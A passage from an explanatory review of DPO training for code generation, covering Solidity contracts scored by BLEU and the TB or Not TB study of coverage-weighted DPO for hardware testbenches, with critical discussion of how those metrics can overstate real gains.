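The DPO runs used the same chosen contracts and equally large datasets, so the differences in their results come from the rejected contracts. General logic errors, such as flipped comparisons, had little effect here, and similar edits in *PLUM* had lowered its models' scores. Solidity-specific edits raised BLEU by 2.5 to 4.6 points when used in moderation, but when the script altered 70 percent of the security-relevant places, all three models scored below their starting point.

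These gains probably do not reflect safer contracts. Restoring one deleted check changes a few tokens out of more than a thousand, which can barely move BLEU, so the models' output must have changed much more than that. DPO may have taught the models to write longer contracts, because deleting checks makes the rejected ones shorter, and BLEU penalizes output that is shorter than the reference. The team's other measure, which compares numerical representations of the tokens, also rose, but it too rewards similarity to the reference.

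Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure guarantees that a contract compiles, passes tests or is secure. A more direct test would be to count how often the generated contracts contain the checks that the script had deleted, which would not require running the contracts.

### Hardware tests scored by coverage

Engineers simulate a circuit design before it goes to manufacturing. A program called a testbench supplies the input signals, and coverage measures how much of the design those signals exercise. If the testbench never triggers a reset, for instance, the branch that handles resets stays uncovered. Full coverage doesn't prove that the design is correct or that the testbench would notice a wrong output.

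In *TB or Not TB*, Nadimi, Filom and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two testbenches for each design. A simulator measured their coverage, and the testbench with the higher average coverage became the chosen answer. This produced 182,870 pairs. All the simulation took place before training, so no simulator had to run during it.

The loss multiplies β by the coverage gap between the two testbenches, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With the reported β of 0.2, a scaled gap of 0.5 gives an effective β of 0.1, and a gap of 0.05 gives 0.01. At the start of training, the pair with the larger coverage gap has ten times the weight in the gradient, so pairs with nearly equal coverage have little influence early on. The larger weight also falls faster, and the two weights become equal once the log-probability gap within each pair has widened by about 31.

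The labels average code coverage, branch coverage and functional coverage, but functional coverage counts conditions that the testbench itself defines. A testbench that defines only a few easy conditions can therefore score well on it. Nadimi and colleagues warn that their functional-coverage results show only that a model can write conditions that compile, and the same problem affects the labels they trained on.

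They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and sampled 20 testbenches per design. They report that the best of the 20 achieved up to 77 percent more coverage, in relative terms, than the untrained 8B model. The best result also beat Claude's by up to 57 percent, but the metric is given as functional coverage in the results section and code coverage in the introduction. The trained models' average over all 20 attempts was lower than Claude's. The best of 20 is still a realistic measure because an engineer with a simulator can run all 20 and keep the one with the highest coverage.

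In the study's direct comparison of losses, SFT alone helped only a little, and ordinary DPO did worse than the coverage-weighted version. The differences among the untrained, SFT and DPO models were hard to see at 4B, so the team repeated the comparison at 14B. These results and the headline figures come from a proprietary dataset with more detailed design descriptions. Training on the public pairs with the same procedure gave lower coverage.
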